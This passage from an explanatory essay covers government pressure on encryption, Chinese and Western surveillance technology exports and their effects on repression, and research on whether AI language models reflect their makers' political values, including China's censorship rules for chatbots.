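The default has held up fairly well against government pressure. Judges in Brazil blocked WhatsApp three times in 2015 and 2016 for failing to hand over data, and higher courts restored it each time. India passed rules in 2021 that would require messaging services to trace a message to its first sender. WhatsApp challenged them, and in 2024 told a court that it would leave India if it had to break its encryption. American officials had long complained about encrypted messages too. But in December 2024, after Chinese hackers got into American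 phone networks, officials advised people to use encrypted apps. The hackers had reached systems that phone companies maintain for court-ordered wiretaps, the kind of risk critics of the Clipper chip had warned about.

### Apple's dispute with the United Kingdom

An optional feature has been less widely adopted. Apple normally holds the keys to its customers' iCloud backups and photos, so it can give police the contents. Customers who turn on Advanced Data Protection keep the keys on their own devices, but most never turn it on, according to TechRepublic's *Apple Breaks Silence on UK Probe*.

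In early 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to maintain access to iCloud data, reportedly for users anywhere in the world. In February Apple stopped offering new British customers Advanced Data Protection, its optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud. Apple says it has never built a backdoor and never will, and that iMessage remains end-to-end encrypted in Britain. But an ordinary iCloud backup includes a key to the customer's messages, so for many people losing Advanced Data Protection also weakens the protection of iMessage.

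The American government now defended encryption, at least for Americans. Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, announced in August 2025 that Britain had "agreed to drop its mandate". The next month the Home Office issued a second order, which Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge* describes as aimed at British users. The Financial Times reported that Washington was no longer pressing Britain to withdraw it. This suggests that American officials cared more about protecting their own citizens' data than about encryption for everyone.

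Apple's first legal challenge ended after the change of orders, and Apple brought another in July 2026. The government refused to confirm that any order existed, although newspapers had been citing its officials for more than a year. On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026) rejected the claim that confirmation would harm national security. Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) stresses that the ruling is narrow. The tribunal confirmed the order but hasn't decided whether it is lawful. It will probably hear that question in the first half of 2027.

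A government spokesperson said the order "simply requires" Apple to maintain its existing ability to help investigators, according to *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026). But Apple can do that for customers with Advanced Data Protection only if it gets their keys back. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) reports that new British customers still couldn't turn the feature on as of 21 November. Existing users will have to turn it off to keep their accounts, though Apple hadn't set a deadline.

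So far, Britain has changed what Apple offers only in Britain. Apple can easily limit the change to one country because each backup belongs to one customer in one country, so Bradford's condition of an indivisible product doesn't hold. Messages between countries are harder to divide. If WhatsApp had to weaken encryption for its British users, everyone who wrote to them would lose protection too, which makes default message encryption somewhat safer from government orders than Apple's backups. It is hard to know how much safer, because companies that receive such orders may not say so. WhatsApp asked to take part in the Apple case in 2025, and the tribunal refused.

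### China's own ciphers

China has kept much more control. It blocks WhatsApp and Signal, and in 2024 Apple removed both from its Chinese app store on government orders. A local company runs iCloud in mainland China and stores the data there. A 2015 counter-terrorism law requires telecoms and internet companies to help the authorities decrypt communications. China's Cryptography Law, in force since 2020, lets businesses sell and use commercial encryption more freely than before, but operators of critical infrastructure must use encryption that meets state requirements.

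The Chinese government also promotes its own algorithms. SM2 does a similar job to the American elliptic-curve standards, and SM4 encrypts data with a 128-bit key, as AES can. Both use mathematics that researchers around the world developed, but with them Beijing doesn't have to rely on an American agency's choices. After Dual EC, avoiding that reliance was a reasonable precaution, whatever other motives the government had.

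China ran into the same distrust when it kept a cipher secret. In 2003 it announced that all wireless equipment sold in the country would have to use a Chinese security standard, WAPI. Foreign companies would have had to work with selected Chinese firms to get the cipher. The United States objected, and China shelved the requirement in 2004. It published the cipher, now called SM4, in January 2006, but ISO rejected WAPI two months later. ISO adopted SM4 in 2021, fifteen years after outside researchers were first able to examine it.

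In February 2025 a Chinese standards institute invited researchers worldwide to propose ciphers that could withstand quantum computers. In the United States, NIST had been running a competition for the same purpose since 2016 and had already published its first standards. Although China was unwilling to rely on the ciphers NIST selected, it had adopted much of NIST's procedure for selecting them.

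## Surveillance exports and the buyers who use them

Chinese companies have announced more foreign sales of AI surveillance than those of any other country. They sell cameras that recognise faces, control rooms where police can search a whole city's video, and filtering equipment for national firewalls. The Washington Post's editorial board wrote in 2020 that China was exporting such tools to "build a world in its image". In this case, the leader whose values might become norms is the Chinese state, although companies do the selling.

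China's aims are harder to define than American aims for the atomic bomb or the internet. Abroad, Chinese officials promote "digital sovereignty", the idea that every government should control the internet on its own territory, while at home they use surveillance to keep the Communist Party in power. A foreign government can agree with digital sovereignty and use Chinese surveillance equipment for its own purposes.

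### Who sells surveillance AI, and to whom

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, April 2025) has the fullest count of sales. The economists started from a list of sources compiled by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, then searched the websites and press coverage of nearly 2,900 surveillance companies. They found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, from 36 exporting countries to 136 importing ones. Chinese companies made 250 of these deals and American companies 215. Among the 100 largest economies, China sold to 83 and the United States to 57.

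China is a large exporter in general, so these totals might not reflect a particular strength in surveillance. The economists compared surveillance AI with other frontier goods, such as robots and drones. For each pair of countries and each type of product, they checked whether any trade took place. After allowing for distance and the size of each economy, they found that China was about as likely as other exporters to sell a given country other frontier goods. Its advantage over other exporters was about 47 percentage points larger in surveillance AI than in those goods. The American advantage was the second largest, more than ten points behind.

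This comparison is fairly rough. Trade statistics have no category for AI, so the surveillance figures come from announcements, while the figures for other technologies come from customs records. Sixteen product categories represent frontier technology, and some are as broad as cars and aircraft. American companies also might not announce sales to dictators, but the economists got similar results when they excluded the United States.

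Part of China's advantage probably comes from its companies' work for the Chinese police. In earlier work, the same economists found that Chinese companies with police contracts gained access to government data, such as video from street cameras, and used it to develop new products. These companies then became more likely to export. The Chinese government's desire to watch its citizens has therefore influenced which products are on the market and how good they are. A leader's values can affect other countries in this way, but only where governments already want the products.

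Chinese sales also lean towards less democratic countries. On average, an autocracy or weak democracy made 2.2 deals with Chinese companies and 0.8 with American ones, while a mature democracy made 1.6 and 2.4. Compared with China's sales of other frontier goods, its surveillance AI was about 22 percentage points more likely to reach an autocracy or weak democracy than a mature democracy. By the same comparison, American sales did not lean either way. Even so, mature democracies accounted for nearly half of China's deals.

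American companies may have left these customers to China by refusing to serve them. IBM, Microsoft and Google have all announced limits on such sales, starting in 2018. But they are only three of the 23 American companies in the data, and China's sales already leaned toward these customers before 2018, though less strongly.

### Unrest and declining institutions

Beraja and colleagues also found that autocracies and weak democracies were 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to make a surveillance AI deal with China in a year when political unrest rose sharply (by one standard deviation). They found no increase in deals in the years before or after. They also found no similar increase in mature democracies, in purchases of American surveillance AI, or in purchases of other Chinese frontier goods. Purchases of Chinese weapons did follow the same pattern, which suggests that governments buy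 both when they fear unrest.

The link is plausible, but the estimates are barely statistically significant, and some aren't significant at all. The measure of unrest includes news reports of demands and disapproval as well as protests and violence. Because the figures are yearly, it's also unclear whether a deal came before or after that year's protests.

The most alarming result concerns elections. Among 46 autocracies and weak democracies, those that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during years of high unrest saw their elections become less free and fair between the mid-2000s and about 2020. Only one of the 21 heaviest buyers became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 others. (With so few countries, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five.)

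The economists reject the conclusion that Chinese cameras damaged these countries' institutions. A president who has decided to stay in power may buy cameras, harass the opposition and keep out election monitors in the same few years. The decision would then explain both the purchase and the worse elections. Figures for American exports also fit this explanation. When such governments bought surveillance AI from the United States during unrest, their elections deteriorated by about as much, although that estimate is less precise. If the equipment carried its maker's political values, elections should have deteriorated less after purchases from the United States.

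### What Huawei's equipment changed

In *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (2025), Carter and Carter came closer to measuring cause and effect. They studied Huawei, the world's largest maker of telecommunications equipment, using records of 153 projects in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. The projects were worth about $1.6 billion, about 90% of which went to communications. The networks usually include devices that can inspect and block internet traffic.

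Governments that buy from Huawei differ from those that don't, so comparing the two groups directly would be misleading. Carter and Carter used a version of the synthetic control method, which builds an imaginary twin for each buyer:

1. They took a country that had received a Huawei project and for which they had at least five earlier years of data.
2. They studied how repression had risen and fallen over time in countries with the same type of government, relying mainly on those that never received a project.
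3. They combined these patterns so that the result matched the buyer's own record before the project as closely as possible.
4. They continued the combination into later years as an estimate of what would have happened without Huawei. The difference between that estimate and what did happen is the effect of the project.

Carter and Carter found that digital repression in autocracies rose after the projects. Internet filtering, internet shutdowns and social media monitoring each rose by 20% to 25% of the average gap between autocracies and democracies, and arrests for online posts rose by about 10% of that gap. Most of the effects appeared after a year or two and then held steady or grew. Ten years after a project, the effect on shutdowns had reached about 35% of the gap.

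Their estimates for filtering are slightly lower than this summary suggests. The average autocracy scores 0.94 on the filtering scale and the average democracy −1.28, a gap of 2.22. Projects worth at least $1 million raised filtering by about 0.40, or 18% of the gap, which is still a substantial effect for a telecommunications contract. The figure ranges from 13% to 22% depending on the minimum project size.

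In democracies, Carter and Carter found no clear or consistent effect. Shutdowns and arrests fell slightly, while filtering and monitoring rose slightly, with one of the filtering estimates statistically significant at the 5% level. The estimated rise in monitoring was at least half as large as in autocracies, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The contrast between democracies and autocracies is therefore convincing for shutdowns but much less so for monitoring. Democracies with weak courts, media and civil society were more likely to order shutdowns and monitor social media after buying from Huawei.

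The repression scores come from experts, who might rate a country as more repressive because it has many Chinese projects. Carter and Carter checked for this bias and found that Chinese aid and weapons had no similar effect on the scores. Neither did the general growth of internet access. A harder problem is that rulers may sign contracts because they are already planning a crackdown. If nothing in the country's earlier record reveals the plan, its imaginary twin won't reflect it, and the method will attribute to Huawei repression that the ruler would have tried anyway.

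Even a ruler who planned a crackdown needed equipment to carry it out, so Huawei most likely made repression easier for governments that wanted it. Its filtering devices were in 72 countries, and researchers had documented censorship with them in at least 18. More governments may censor without being caught, but many buyers seem to have used the devices for something else.

### Costa Rica and Uganda

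Costa Rica, one of Latin America's strongest democracies, was the fourth-largest recipient of Huawei projects by value. The projects helped raise the share of Costa Ricans online from 36.5% in 2010 to 82.7% in 2021. During the same period, President Carlos Alvarado quietly set up a unit that gathered confidential personal data from other government bodies, which he later said was meant to improve policy. When the unit became public knowledge in 2020, prosecutors raided the presidential offices, senior officials resigned, the legislature held hearings and Alvarado closed the unit.

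Carter and Carter don't link the unit to Huawei's equipment, so the case is better evidence of how Costa Rica treats misuse of data in general than of how it used Chinese technology. Still, a president who had used Huawei's network to spy on opponents would have faced the same prosecutors.

Uganda's constitution guarantees privacy too, but President Yoweri Museveni has been in power since 1986 and faces few such checks. In 2015 the Chinese ambassador handed over a small "Safe City" system with 20 cameras in Kampala. By 2018 the security services were following Bobi Wine, a musician and leading opponent of Museveni. They put spyware on his phone but needed help to use it. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that Huawei engineers, who shared an office with the police, helped them read his encrypted messages and track his location. Huawei denied this. The same year Uganda bought a $126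 million facial recognition system from the company.

If the newspaper's account is right, Huawei supplied skilled labour as well as equipment. That would make the company more responsible for what happened, but the Ugandan police chose the target. In 2010, well before it received the cameras, Uganda passed a law allowing the interception of private communications.

Venezuela is a better example of a government that learned from China what to want. It sent advisers there to study the national identity card, and the Chinese company ZTE later helped build a "fatherland card" linked to a database of citizens' party membership, finances and medical histories. One adviser recalled that "what we saw in China changed everything". Venezuela's government was already becoming more authoritarian, but the visit seems to have given it a new idea of what was possible.

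### Why the studies disagree about who buys

Carter and Carter found that Huawei's projects went mainly to populous and poorer countries and to those that already received Chinese aid. Once they accounted for these differences, autocracies were no more likely than democracies to get a project. This seems to contradict the tilt toward autocracies that Beraja and colleagues found.

In Brookings' *Dealing with demand for China's global surveillance exports* (2020), the political scientist Sheena Greitens had reported a result closer to Carter and Carter's. She found little correlation between a country's level of democracy and its adoption of Chinese surveillance platforms. Countries were more likely to adopt them if they mattered strategically to China or had a lot of crime. In *China, Regime Security, & Authoritarian Collaboration* (2025), she told a US congressional commission that newer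 work with Edward Goldring had found that the best predictor of which countries received the technology was whether they had a strategic partnership with China, and at what level.

| Study | What it counts | Sample | Who is more likely to buy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beraja and colleagues | Announced sales of surveillance AI, mainly facial recognition | The 100 largest economies, 2008–2021 | Autocracies and weak democracies |
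| Carter and Carter | Huawei projects, mostly communications networks | 64 recipient countries, 2000–2017 | Populous and poorer countries, and recipients of Chinese aid |
| Brookings | Chinese public security and surveillance platforms | Worldwide, up to 2020 | Countries with high crime or strategic value to China |
| Greitens and Goldring | Chinese surveillance technology | Worldwide | Strategic partners of China |

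The studies disagree mostly because they count different products. Almost every government wants a cheap phone network, and Huawei's equipment can cost up to 30% less than its competitors'. Facial recognition has fewer uses, and one of them is watching political opponents, so it makes sense that facial recognition attracts more autocrats.

Whether China appears to sell mainly to autocracies or to all kinds of governments also depends on which countries a study includes and how it classifies them. By value, about 55% of Huawei's projects went to democracies, but Indonesia alone received $391 million. Without Indonesia, autocracies received nearly 70%. In Africa, autocracies received 81%, according to an Africa-only version of *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*. Beraja and colleagues group weak democracies with autocracies, while other studies do not.

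Greitens divides the customers for Chinese security assistance into two kinds. Authoritarian leaders want help staying in power. Other governments want to reduce violent crime, and they find China's help quick, affordable and relevant, while American help is slower and often piecemeal. The second group complicates the view that buyers adopt China's values, because nearly everyone values reducing violent crime.

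Strategic partnership could mean that China steers its technology towards friends, or that friendly governments are more willing to trust Chinese suppliers. Either way, it is evidence that the relationship with the leader affects who buys, but not that it affects how they use what they buy. China also offers much more than equipment. The Strauss Center at the University of Texas reported in June 2026 that China had signed at least 205 police and security agreements since 2006. Police officers who train in China might pick up habits they wouldn't learn from using the equipment, and the studies of equipment sales would miss this.

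Greitens thinks Beijing will keep exporting the tools of authoritarian control where this makes the Communist Party safer, but is unlikely to impose a single model on others. If she is right, China has little reason to care whether its customers govern as it does, and mainly needs them to stay friendly and stable.

### Pakistan changes supplier

Pakistan's national firewall is a rare case in which the supplier changed but the buyer stayed the same. Pakistan was filtering the internet long before it bought Chinese equipment to do so. It blocked YouTube from 2012 to 2016 over a film that insulted the Prophet Muhammad. In 2012 a government fund asked companies to propose a national filter that could block up to 50 million web addresses.

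In 2018 Pakistan's telecommunications regulator issued the first tender for what became the Web Monitoring System, according to slides shown at the Internet Engineering Task Force. The first version used technology from Sandvine, a Canadian company that left Pakistan in 2023 as its work there came under growing scrutiny. The United States put Sandvine on a sanctions list only in February 2024, after the departure that Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025) attributes to American sanctions. To get off the list that October, Sandvine withdrew from dozens of countries and promised to concentrate on democracies. It is now called AppLogic Networks.

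Geedge Networks, a Chinese company, quickly took Sandvine's place. Fang Binxing, often called the father of China's Great Firewall, co-founded the company in 2018. In September 2025 activists published 572 gibibytes of leaked files from Geedge and a related laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The files revealed work in Pakistan, Myanmar, Ethiopia, Kazakhstan and parts of China.

The leaked documents suggest that Geedge built on equipment Sandvine had left behind. AppLogic replied that it had not heard of Geedge, and that any reused hardware was ordinary equipment with no special capability. That may well be true, but it also shows that a supplier can achieve little by leaving. Once the servers were in Pakistan, the Canadian company had no say in who ran them or what they were used for.

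The new firewall, too, contains technology from outside China. Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025) describes a year-long investigation that traced the country's surveillance and censorship technology to companies in China, Germany, France, the United Arab Emirates, Canada and the United States. Besides the old Sandvine servers, the firewall contains hardware from the American company Niagara Networks and software from the French company Thales, according to JURIST's *Investigation ties foreign companies to Pakistan mass surveillance system* (2025). A separate system for intercepting phone calls and messages, from German and Emirati suppliers, can monitor at least four million people at once. Thales said that it "has nothing to do with the surveillance function" of Geedge's product, in a reply quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *China exports censorship tech to authoritarian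 regimes* (2025).

Pakistan also decides what to block. *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* (Tong and Cai, 2025) describes software that lets a client's own staff allow or block individual virtual private networks (VPNs), a common way around filters. InterSecLab, a digital forensics group that analysed the leak, found that censorship rules could be tailored to each region. Pakistan's regulator has acknowledged more than 100,000 cases of blocking, for reasons including morality, national security and incitement to hatred.

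Measurements from inside these countries suggest that they do block different things. For Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues, in *Geedge Cases* (2026), researchers tested long lists of websites to see which ones the censors blocked:

| List of websites | Blocked in China | Blocked in Pakistan | Blocked in Myanmar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The million most popular | 7,821 | 19,406 | 1,713 |
| About 38,000 that volunteers listed as likely targets of censorship | 2,696 | 617 | 109 |

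Pakistan blocked more than twice as many popular sites as China but less than a quarter as many of the likely censorship targets, which include political criticism and human rights sites from around the world. Pornography could explain much of Pakistan's total, since in 2016 the regulator ordered internet providers to block more than 400,000 pornographic sites. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers looked for forged addresses in China and broken connections elsewhere. They also can't show which company's equipment did the blocking. But if Geedge had simply installed China's rules in Pakistan, the two countries' blocking patterns should look more alike.

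Pakistan's government has very different ideas about free expression from Canada's, and after 2023 Sandvine's managers also differed with it, but Pakistan still built its firewall. The change of supplier may have made the system more powerful, especially against VPNs, without changing its purpose.

### What comes with the updates

Tong and Cai argue that Geedge does not sell a neutral tool, and that governments that adopt it are "aligning their concept of 'normal' Internet governance with that of Beijing". They base this on how the system works after the sale, which makes it a stronger argument than the usual claim that Chinese equipment spreads Chinese values.

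Geedge updates the core of the system remotely from China, so new features, often tested there first, can reach every customer. It also keeps a shared database of the computers that people use to get around censorship. If Geedge's system identifies a VPN server in Myanmar, the address can go into the database and from there onto block lists in Pakistan and elsewhere almost at once. InterSecLab adds that Chinese companies also learn from their foreign customers, so experience in Ethiopia could improve censorship in China.

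With some older filters, an internet provider might buy a product, load a list of banned sites and leave it alone. An expert quoted in The Globe and Mail's *Leaked files show a Chinese company is exporting the Great Firewall’s censorship* (2025) explained that a vendor's team now installs the system on the provider's network. A continuing service gives the supplier many more chances to influence a customer than a single sale does. Like the maker of a hosted AI model, Geedge could in principle change the product without asking the customer.

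Shared updates clearly spread Chinese techniques. They also spread a norm if customers begin to treat as normal something they would otherwise have had to justify. The best candidate is VPN blocking, because the product treats VPNs as a threat by default. In Pakistan, though, Geedge made an existing rule much easier to enforce. The country's regulator had told people to register their VPNs by June 2020, about three years before Geedge arrived.

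A customer that started to block subjects only Beijing cares about, such as the Tiananmen massacre or the Falun Gong religious movement, would be better evidence. Sheffey and colleagues note that the leak contains few lists of blocking rules, because those count as sensitive customer data. This fits the view that customers write their own rules, but it also makes the rules hard to check.

Tong and Cai found no explicit orders from the Chinese state in the leak. They still see the exports as part of national strategy, because official plans call for more cooperation with partner countries on digital infrastructure and network security. They also note that Fang has spoken of promoting Chinese solutions to the world, though an executive looking for customers would say the same. Geedge and the Chinese authorities did not answer questions from The Globe and Mail.

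### American companies and China's police

China was once a buyer of American surveillance technology. *Silicon Valley enabled brutal mass detention and surveillance in China, internal documents show* (September 2025), by Dake Kang and Yael Grauer of the Associated Press, draws on leaked emails, government blueprints and marketing material. It concludes that American companies largely designed and built China's surveillance state.

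IBM plays the largest part in their account. In 2009 it worked with Huadi, a Chinese defence contractor, to design a national policing system. The police wanted it to censor the internet and track suspected terrorists, Falun Gong members and even troublesome villagers. IBM's agents in China also sold police i2, a program that finds connections between people in large collections of data. Landasoft, a former agent, copied i2 and used it as the basis of software for the police in Xinjiang. That software flagged hundreds of thousands of people as potential terrorists during the mass detention of Uyghurs.

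Other companies advertised directly to the police. In 2019 Dell used its Chinese social media account to promote a laptop with "all-race recognition". Thermo Fisher marketed DNA kits as suitable for Uyghurs and Tibetans. Nvidia and Intel worked with China's largest surveillance companies to add AI to their cameras.

The companies that replied to the Associated Press said they had obeyed all applicable laws and export controls. IBM said it had cut ties with Landasoft in 2014 and that it didn't know of, and couldn't control, any current misuse of its older systems. Thermo Fisher said its kits work for people worldwide and cannot distinguish between ethnic groups. Nvidia said its relationships with the surveillance companies had ended.

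IBM's defence is partly reasonable, because a company can't recall software that a former partner has copied, just as Sandvine couldn't recall its servers. But the defence doesn't cover the original sales. Some American sales pitches used the Communist Party's phrases, such as "stability maintenance", officials' term for suppressing protest. These companies came from the country that led in the technology, and they adapted to their customer's values to win contracts.

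The companies' claim that they obeyed the law may also be largely true, since the law placed few restrictions on them. After the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, Congress banned exports of police equipment to China. The ban covered items such as handcuffs, but for decades it left out most of the computers, software and cameras that Chinese police came to depend on. While the State Department was paying for tools to get around China's firewall, American companies could legally sell Chinese police much of what the police needed to monitor people using those tools.

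## Whether an AI model carries its maker's values

If any exported technology carries its maker's values, a language model should, because it answers questions about politics and morals and its maker has several chances to influence the answers. A surveillance camera, by contrast, records whatever its owner points it at, so its maker's opinions make little difference after the sale. The leading AI developer is a firm, although the Chinese and American governments have both tried to set values for the models their countries' firms make.

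### Where values enter a model

Values can get into a model, on purpose or by accident, at four points:

1. The training text. The developer first trains a model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of writing, mostly from the internet. The model picks up the assumptions in that writing along with the facts. Developers call the result a base model.
2. Feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second model to predict which answer they will prefer. The developer then adjusts the main model until its answers score well. In a cheaper version, an AI model does the comparing, following written principles.
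3. The model specification, or constitution, which is the developer's published statement of how its model should behave. The developer can use it to write example conversations, to instruct whoever grades the answers, or as training text in its own right.
4. Instructions and filters around the product. A chatbot usually receives hidden instructions before each conversation, and separate software may block a question or delete an answer. The maker can change these within minutes, without any retraining.

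Developers call the training that turns a base model into a chatbot post-training.

Makers have the least control over the training text, because they need so much of it. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched a large public collection of Chinese web text for passages from articles that the Chinese government had scripted or selected. They found more than 3.1 million matching documents, about 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. The matches made up 1.64% of the whole collection, but almost 24% of the documents that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions. Only about 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still have taken in most of the material.

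The researchers then gave Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, extra training on such articles, followed by ordinary post-training in English. After the model had trained on 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80% of its answers to Chinese-language questions about China were more favourable to the government than the original model's answers. Commercial models seem to have absorbed the same material. When OpenAI's GPT-3.5 answered questions about China in both languages, human raters judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the Chinese government 75% of the time. For questions about other subjects, the figure was about 50%.

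Some of that difference may come from what ordinary people write in Chinese, and nobody outside the companies can check this by retraining a commercial model without the state's articles. But Waight and colleagues found a similar pattern across 37 countries whose languages are spoken mainly within their borders. The less free a country's press, the more models tended to give flattering answers about its government when asked in its own language. American models therefore seem to carry some values that their makers never chose, from foreign governments that didn't need a lead in AI to spread them.

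Post-training can matter more than the pretraining text. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared the base and chat versions of models from seven companies. Each model read short accounts of disputes, such as one country shooting down another's aircraft, and chose which country had acted more justifiably. The researchers swapped the countries' roles and order so that neither would affect the result. For the base version of Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, the odds of choosing China were about 0.9 to 1, close to neutral. For the chat version, they were about 18 to 1. At six of the seven companies, post-training moved the model in the direction associated with the maker's country or region.

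The overall pattern is weaker than it sounds, because six of seven models moving in the maker's direction could easily be chance. Two of the six also had base versions that were hard to measure: one almost never gave a usable answer, and the other may already have had some post-training. For Western companies, "the maker's direction" meant becoming less favourable to China, and the French model Mistral disfavoured France unless the researchers questioned it in French. Only Qwen ended up clearly pro-China, and even its final choices split almost evenly when it had to explain its reasoning before answering. All seven models were small, so the largest commercial ones may behave differently.

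These two studies are compatible. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that a base model may have absorbed associations that a forced choice doesn't reveal, and post-training may then bring some of them out. The Llama experiment also shows that post-training doesn't necessarily remove what a model learned from its training text.

### Nineteen models and 3,991 political figures

In the broadest comparison of makers, *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, from heads of state to activists and writers, rather than to give their opinions. Each model was asked in every official UN language it supported (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish). In a new conversation, the same model then rated how positively its description portrayed the person, on a five-point scale.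 The researchers also tagged each person with causes that he or she supported or opposed, so they could compare models on 61 tags.

Models from different regions differed largely as expected. Western models gave relatively high ratings to people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups, while models from Arab countries rated them relatively low. Chinese models gave particularly low ratings to critics of China. When the researchers compared Chinese models answering in Chinese with American models answering in English, the people the American models rated higher by the widest margins were largely Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. Those the Chinese models rated higher by the widest margins were mostly Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

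The language of the prompt mattered at least as much. About 55% of the variation in the ratings lay along a single scale from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism. English, French and Spanish prompts produced ratings towards the progressive end, and Arabic, Chinese and Russian prompts produced ratings towards the nationalist end. Russian prompts tended to produce more criticism of the West, and Chinese prompts more criticism of China's opponents.

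Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini favoured supporters of progressive causes more than other American models did, while Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, favoured supporters of national sovereignty. But the models from OpenAI and Anthropic resembled Grok more than Gemini, which is hard to explain by the politics of the companies' leaders. In China, the model from the search company Baidu was more supportive of China and Russia than Alibaba's was. The researchers think this is because Baidu serves the domestic market and Alibaba wants to compete abroad. If so, both the companies and their customers influenced the models.

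The title is somewhat stronger than the evidence supports. The models' regions and languages overlap too much for the study to fully separate their effects, and the comparison of Chinese and American models changes both at once. The Arab average comes from only two models. Each model graded its own descriptions, so a high score could come from a favorable description or lenient grading. The researchers collected the answers in late 2024, and all the models they used are now old. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, said the effects "may be relatively small when considered in isolation" but could add up as more people use the models (Dolan, 2026, *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*).

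### Answers that shift with the wording

Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was among the more internationally minded Chinese models in one of these studies but the only clearly pro-China one in the other. The studies used different tests and different-sized versions of the model, and several researchers doubt that such tests measure anything stable.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five leading models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They changed only the order of the possible answers, or whether the model had to reply with a number or in words. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries. They also repeated an earlier experiment in which models had to choose between outcomes such as saving ten lives in the United States or ten in Nigeria. That experiment's main findings disappeared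 when the models could also say that they were indifferent.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked twelve models ten questions from a global values survey, on subjects such as God, abortion and national pride. For each model and question, they compared how much the model's answer varied when they repeated or reworded the prompt with how much the models differed from one another. The variation within the model was larger in 42% of cases. Changing the tone of the instructions moved one model as far on a map of the world's cultures as some countries are from each other.

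Yet every model that answered enough questions to be placed on the map fell in its more Western half, including four from China. An Arabic model refused too many questions to be placed. Nguyen and Ahmad suspect that the Western tilt comes partly from their English-only survey. Their noise measure undermines any precise ranking of the models, but it isn't evidence against the tilt. If nearly all models give Western answers, the differences between them will be small, and even modest noise will exceed them.

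Other work also suggests that broad findings are more reliable than exact ones. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gave five models a political questionnaire in English, Spanish and French. All five were on the economic left in every language, but their exact positions varied. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) found that the choice of method can make a model's values look closer to a population's than they are, or further away.

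The objection about wording applies less to Buyl and colleagues, who used thousands of open descriptions instead of a few multiple-choice questions. The subject of the question also matters. Chinese models look fairly Western when asked in English about abortion or religion, but they look Chinese when asked about a Chinese dissident, a subject on which the Chinese government has instructed their makers.

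### Core socialist values

China's rules for generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes democracy and freedom as well as patriotism. The rules also ban content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity, and these bans probably matter more in practice. The rules cover services for the public in mainland China, so a company that offers a model only abroad doesn't have to follow them.

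Before launching a service that could influence public opinion, a company must complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. By November 2025, 611 services had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. Technical requirements from 2024, which a national standard has since largely taken over, explain what the assessment involves:

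- Testers read at least 4,000 samples of the training text, and at least 96% must be acceptable.
- The company keeps a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. In a sample of at least 1,000, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
- The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should refuse.
- It may refuse no more than 5% of a set that it should answer, which includes questions about China's political system and history.

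The regulator also checks services after launch. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, by Pan and Xu, describes a campaign between April and July 2025 in which the regulator got Baichuan to stop using questionable data sources and other companies to improve their filters. The Chinese government therefore acts on the training text, the finished model and the software around it.

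Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused about 60% of the time, DeepSeek's 36%, Baidu's 32%, and ChatGLM, which began at a Beijing university, 10%. No model from outside China refused more than 3% of the time. The Chinese models also gave more completely wrong answers. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

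Censored training text could explain some of this. But in that case the Chinese models should have answered much more freely in English than in Chinese, and the gap between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and foreign models. Weaker technology is also unlikely to explain it, because the Chinese models refused far less often on 30 less sensitive topics. ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only one of the four whose tested version came out before the rules took effect. That fits the view that the rules caused the refusals, but ChatGLM's academic origins may also explain its low refusal rate, and Pan and Xu don't claim to have proved the cause.

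Counting refusals probably understates the effect of the rules, because a company allowed to refuse only a few questions has to find acceptable answers to the rest. DeepSeek's model, the newest of the four, refused less often than Baichuan's but gave completely wrong answers about 22% of the time, compared with about 8% for Baichuan's. Users may also find it harder to recognise censorship in a wrong or evasive answer than in a refusal.

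### Neutrality as a condition of sale

The American government has tried to influence models through what it buys. On 23 July 2025, the same day he signed the order on AI exports, President Trump also signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Under this order, federal agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

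| | Chinese rules of 2023 | American order of 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it covers | Generative AI services for the public in mainland China | Language models that federal agencies buy |
| What it requires | Upholding core socialist values and avoiding prohibited content | Truth-seeking and ideological neutrality |
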